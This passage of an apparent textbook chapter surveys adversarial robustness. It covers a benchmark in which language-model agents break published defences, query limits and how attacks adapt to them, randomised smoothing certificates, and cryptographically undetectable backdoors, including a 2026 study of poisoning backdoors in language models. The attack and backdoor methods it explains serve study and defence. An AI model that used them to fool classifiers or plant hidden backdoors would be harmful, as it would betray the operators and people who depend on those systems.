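*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analyses have broken more than thirty peer-reviewed defences. The benchmark measures whether AI agents based on language models can break such defences on their own. An agent receives the paper and code for a defence and must produce images that fool it. The score is the defence's remaining accuracy, which a program can check.

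The researchers selected 211 papers with public code, but after a few hours of work on each they could run the defences from only 46. Most of the others failed because of outdated software or missing instructions. The 46 papers provided 51 implementations. Another 24 came from a self-study course, whose teachers had rewritten them to be easy to analyse.

In the final version of their study, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that the best combination of agents broke 87% of the course versions and 37% of the original implementations. Claude Opus 4, the strongest single model they mention, broke 79% and 30%, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% and 13%. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from working with untidy research code, although the two groups also contain different defences. A successful attack doesn't always refute the original paper, because some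 implementations are simplified or use poor settings. The figures are from 2025, and newer models can probably break more.

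## Restricting queries and certifying robustness from outside

The operator of an online classifier can limit what each query returns and how many queries a user may send. These limits do not change the robust error, but they can make harmful perturbations harder to find.

### What the operator can restrict

The simplest restriction is to return labels without scores. This stops an adversary from measuring slopes directly, but Xu and colleagues showed by calculation that label-only attacks lose little accuracy once they have found the boundary. It also hurts honest users who rely on the scores, such as a moderator who checks only doubtful cases by hand.

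An operator can also accept only ordinary 8-bit images without inconveniencing most users. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) tested the RayS attack on a commercial detector of sexual images that has this restriction, so the attack could not measure changes smaller than 1/255. The attack did worse there, with a median ℓ∞ distance of 32/255, compared with 8/255 on research networks without the restriction. The researchers think rounding probably explains the difference.

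A limit on the number of queries stops the least efficient attacks, such as the original Boundary Attack, which needed more than 100,000. It is much less useful against newer attacks. RayS took a median of 328 queries to reach a perturbation of 8/255 on an ImageNet network, and Debenedetti and colleagues note that a Facebook user can upload 1,000 images in one album. A limit low enough to stop RayS would therefore block ordinary use.

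Randomised answers harm honest users, and an adversary can average out the noise. If the operator returns the wrong label 10% of the time, a binary search of ten queries on the unit interval gets ten correct answers only 35% of the time. If the adversary sends each query five times and takes the majority, this rises to 92%, for 50 queries in total. The operator can prevent this by always giving the same answer to the same input, but the adversary can then query several points close together. Averaging also works against real defences, such as Parametric Noise Injection.

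The operator can also store every query and compare each new one with those before it, since a search involves many similar inputs. Suppose a detector on the interval raises an alarm when two queries are less than 0.01 apart. The binary search for the threshold at 0.5 triggers the alarm on the fifth query, at 0.49375. By then the adversary knows the threshold to within 0.0125, so the detector limits the precision of the attack but doesn't prevent it.

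Honest users also send near-copies, such as several shots of the same scene or edited versions of one picture, so a strict detector raises false alarms. A detector that compares queries only within an account misses an adversary that uses many accounts. An adversary that prepares its changes on a substitute network hardly needs to query the target, although such attacks are usually weaker.

### Counting flagged queries

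Many classifiers exist to catch forbidden content, and a query that the classifier flags as forbidden can cost the sender an account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore argue that the total number of queries is the wrong measure of an attack's cost. They propose

cost = c₀ · (all queries) + c₁ · (flagged queries),

where c₁ is much larger than c₀. Existing attacks do badly by this measure. The table gives the median number of queries each attack needed on an ImageNet network to reach a median ℓ2 distance of 10 or a median ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, with the original class of each image counted as forbidden.

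| Attack | Norm | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | ℓ∞ | 328 | 244 |

If a platform closes an account after ten flagged uploads, RayS uses up 25 accounts for a single image.

Attackers can adapt by sending fewer queries that the classifier flags and more that it permits. A version of RayS redesigned this way needed 103 to 181 flagged queries on three tasks, less than half as many as the original, while making only 2 to 3.5 times as many queries overall. The tradeoff is much worse for the attacker when changes are measured in ℓ2. The stealthiest version of HopSkipJump reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but multiplied unflagged ones by 350 to 1,400. It is worthwhile only if one flagged query is as bad for the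 attacker as about 1,000 unflagged ones, and a query limit would probably catch it.

This measure suits moderation and malware filters better than classifiers with no forbidden class, such as one that identifies birds. An attacker can also avoid the penalty by practising elsewhere. The commercial detector in the experiment charged the same for every query because its customers are expected to submit forbidden images, so an attacker could practise on such a service before uploading anything to a platform that uses the same detector.

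### Harmful changes that are hard to compute

Cryptography may provide a stronger barrier than a query limit. Harmful perturbations would still exist, but no efficient algorithm could find them. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) used digital signatures to construct tasks with this property in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature for a new message.

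The construction starts from any task and any classifier h for it, however vulnerable. Each input x now comes with a short signature on x and the public key needed to check it, with a fresh pair of keys for every input. An error-correcting code protects the public key, so the classifier can recover it even after many changes. The new classifier checks the signature, returns h(x) if it is valid and abstains otherwise. An efficient adversary can try three things:

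- It can change x and keep the signature. The check then fails and the classifier abstains, which doesn't count as a successful attack.
- It can change only the signature. The classifier still sees the original x, so it gives the same label or abstains.
- It can replace the public key with one of its own and sign a changed x. This takes more changes than the code can correct, which exceeds the budget.

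Suppose h is wrong on 2% of unaltered inputs, and changing ten bits of x can fool it on 90% of inputs. Let the signature have 512 bits, and let the code correct up to 5,000 changed bits. An efficient adversary that can change up to 5,000 bits then causes an error rate of about 2%. An adversary with unlimited computing time can try signatures until one is valid, and so reach a 90% error rate by changing at most 522 bits.

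The construction still needs a budget, because an adversary without one can replace the whole input, including the key. It also needs an honest source that signs each input before the adversary changes it. A camera could sign its photographs, but a signature doesn't help against a spammer who both writes and signs the message.

Garg and colleagues also give a version that never abstains. It repeats the signature so often that the adversary can't change every copy, but it works only for a specially built task. In the other direction, they prove that any such gap between efficient and unlimited adversaries requires problems that are hard on average, if an efficient algorithm can sample the data. Without hard problems of this kind, an efficient adversary could find the harmful changes too. (This hardness protects the classifier, unlike the hardness that prevents a learner from finding a robust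 one.)

The approach fails for some data. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, consider inputs with n independent features and a classifier that is wrong on a constant fraction of inputs. They prove that an efficient adversary can change on the order of √n features of almost any input to produce one that the classifier gets wrong. The adversary needs only fresh samples and queries to the classifier and the true labelling rule. The concentration results described earlier proved that such errors are nearby, and this theorem shows that an adversary can also find them quickly.

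The theorem doesn't apply to the signature construction because a signature depends on the message, so the features aren't independent. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph aren't independent either, but photographs carry no signatures, so neither result settles whether computational hardness can protect an image classifier.

### Randomised smoothing

A defender can also use noise to prove that small perturbations won't change the label. Randomised smoothing turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, using only queries to f. To label x, g repeatedly adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value of x, queries f on the result, and returns the class that f outputs most often.

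Let A be the most likely class under noise, with probability pA, and let no other class have a probability above pB. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g returns A for every input within ℓ2 distance

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

of x. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The derivation looks for the base classifier that would suffer most from a perturbation of length r:

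1. Moving x by r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r, or r/σ standard deviations, in the direction of the perturbation.
2. Many base classifiers return A with probability pA around x. By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests, the worst of them has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation, and the cloud moves straight towards it. The boundary lies Φ⁻¹(pA) standard deviations from x, so after the move the probability of A is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). For any other base classifier it is at least this high.
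3. By the same argument, the probability of any other class rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ).
4. A remains the most likely class as long as Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ. Solving for r gives r < R.

For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −2.326, so

R = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16.

On a CIFAR-10 image, this radius is more than twice the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. It also covers every ℓ∞ change of up to about 5/255, but not the usual 8/255. On a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, the same radius covers ℓ∞ changes of less than one brightness level.

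The formula can't be improved without more information about f, because for every perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same pA and pB makes g's prediction change.

### What a certificate costs

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the tester estimates it from noisy copies of the input and uses a lower confidence bound. Even if all copies get the same label, the bound stays below 1, which limits the certified radius. At 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.5, the largest radius the tester can certify is 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.23 with 1,000 and 1.9 with 100,000.

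Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each ImageNet image, which took 110 seconds per image. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images this way takes more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 copies, but g abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An adversary can force many more abstentions with changes slightly smaller than R.

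*RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result of the vote and calibrates its predictions on held-out data. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also proposes certificates that take less computation, with guarantees that hold on average over inputs. Such a guarantee can be wrong for a particular image, even if few images are affected.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that g labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the budget. The table gives the ImageNet results from 2019 and two CIFAR-10 results under ℓ1 from *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), one for its own method and one for the best earlier method in its comparison, which dates from 2020.

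| Radius | ImageNet, ℓ2, 2019 | CIFAR-10, ℓ1, 2020 method | CIFAR-10, ℓ1, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 69.8% | 86.1% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 59.4% | 85.0% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 43.7% | 82.7% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29.2% | 81.0% |

The 2026 figures warrant more caution than the others. The method calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network instead of sampling it, so the certificate is only as reliable as the approximation. The ℓ1 radius of 3 is also only a quarter of the usual budget of 12.

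A larger σ allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. In the ImageNet experiments, the classifier that did best at a radius of 0.5 had 67% accuracy on unaltered images, and the one that did best at 3.0 had 44%. The base classifier also has to be trained on noisy images, since ordinary training doesn't prepare it for them.

### Estimating robust error with witness sets

Smoothing replaces the classifier, but a buyer or regulator may want to measure the robust error of an existing classifier using only queries. Ashtiani and colleagues ask when this is possible. The tester knows which class H the classifier belongs to and has random inputs from the data distribution. It must estimate the robust error to within ε, using a number of queries that doesn't depend on the classifier or the distribution.

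The tester can succeed if every input x has a finite witness set. This is a set of points whose labels determine, for every classifier in H, whether some permitted change to x alters the classifier's label. If the classifiers divide the plane with a line and the budget is measured in ℓ1, x and the four corners of the diamond around it form a witness set. The tester can then estimate the robust error to within five percentage points with 95% confidence by using 738 random inputs and five queries for each, or 3,690 queries in all.

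A finite witness set exists if classifiers in H can cut only finitely many smallest pieces from the perturbation set. For the diamond, these pieces are the corners. A Euclidean disc has no finite witness set because a line can cut off an arbitrarily thin sliver.

The tester can still get a useful answer for the disc if it accepts a tolerance γ. It queries the corners of a polygon that contains the disc of radius r and fits inside the disc of radius (1 + γ)r. If a line cuts the smaller disc, at least one corner is on the other side of the line from the centre. The estimate then lies between the robust errors for the two radii, to within ε. Eight corners are enough for a tolerance of 10%, and 23 for 1%.

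Even tolerance doesn't help with classifiers that label a single point 1 and all others 0. This class has a VC dimension of only 1, but the tester can't determine whether the point labeled 1 is close to x unless it happens to query that point.

A tester therefore has to know the classifier's hypothesis class to choose a witness set. For thresholds on the unit interval, querying x and the two ends of its perturbation set is enough. The same three queries can easily miss a narrow hidden flaw in a classifier that isn't a threshold. A tester who receives a neural network from a stranger can't assume that it belongs to such a simple class.

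### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in a classifier, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's answer for any input by altering that input slightly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. If the company plants a backdoor, it can sell rejected customers the alteration that gets their loan approved.

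Here the attacker uses digital signatures, which Garg and colleagues used to protect the classifier. The backdoored classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature on it. If the signature is valid, the classifier changes its answer. Otherwise it behaves like the original. The company can sign any message with its secret key. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the two classifiers differ.

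Suppose a 512-bit signature is stored in the lowest bits of 512 colour values in an image. Adding it changes each value by at most 1/255, an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.09. If the original classifier had no adversarial examples, the backdoored one has a robust error of 100%, yet any efficient tester using queries would conclude that it is perfectly robust. A long enough search would find the flaw hidden on the unit interval, but here the tester would have to forge a signature.

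Someone who reads the program might notice that it checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give another construction for networks with one hidden layer of random features. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and manipulates only the random numbers. Under standard assumptions about the difficulty of lattice problems, no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor, even with all the weights and training data. Unlike the signature version, this backdoor uses the same change for every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can copy it.

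These results rule out any efficient general test that certifies the robustness of a classifier from an untrusted source. They don't contradict the smoothing theorem, because smoothing certifies only g, not f. With σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.09 shifts the distribution of noisy copies by only 0.18 standard deviations. If f returns A for 99% of the copies around x, it still returns A for at least 98.4% of those around the altered input, whether or not f has a backdoor. f itself remains vulnerable, so the bank has to use g for its decisions and draw the noise itself.

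Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a similar averaging method and prove that it removes the effect of backdoors that rely on input changes much smaller than σ. But a trainer who knows σ can prepare a backdoor that needs larger changes and survives the noise. The defender can respond by increasing σ, but this reduces accuracy.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Smoothing makes the answer stable around x but doesn't make it correct. A trainer can make f wrong throughout a neighbourhood of one chosen input, such as a favoured person's tax return, with almost no effect on overall accuracy. f then mislabels all the noisy copies, so g certifies the wrong answer.

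*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by querying the classifier far from the chosen input. The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

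The same approach works for classifiers and other models if the true labels follow a suitable rule. If the labels are close to a linear function or a polynomial, the defender can compute a reliable answer for one input from the model's answers at several random points. Each point on its own looks like ordinary data, so the trainer can't corrupt many of them without lowering the model's measured accuracy. If the rule depends on only a few features, or a shallow decision tree can express it, the defender can produce an entire clean model. All the assumptions concern the true labels rather than the model. Nobody has shown that the labels of photographs have this kind of structure.

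Defenders can also demand proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm, but they must make sure that the random numbers are genuine too. Further training may not help, because a trainer can build any network so that gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged.

An attacker who can only contribute mislabelled training examples is much weaker. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such an attacker can't plant a backdoor whose trigger rule is too hard for others to learn. The training process has to learn the rule from the poisoned labels, so a defender with as many labelled examples of the trigger can run the same process and learn it too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. The attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the text,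 and both stayed at chance level when it was a cryptographically hard rule. The proof doesn't cover the backdoors of 2022, which enter through the program or the random numbers. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which may be hard to obtain before an attack.
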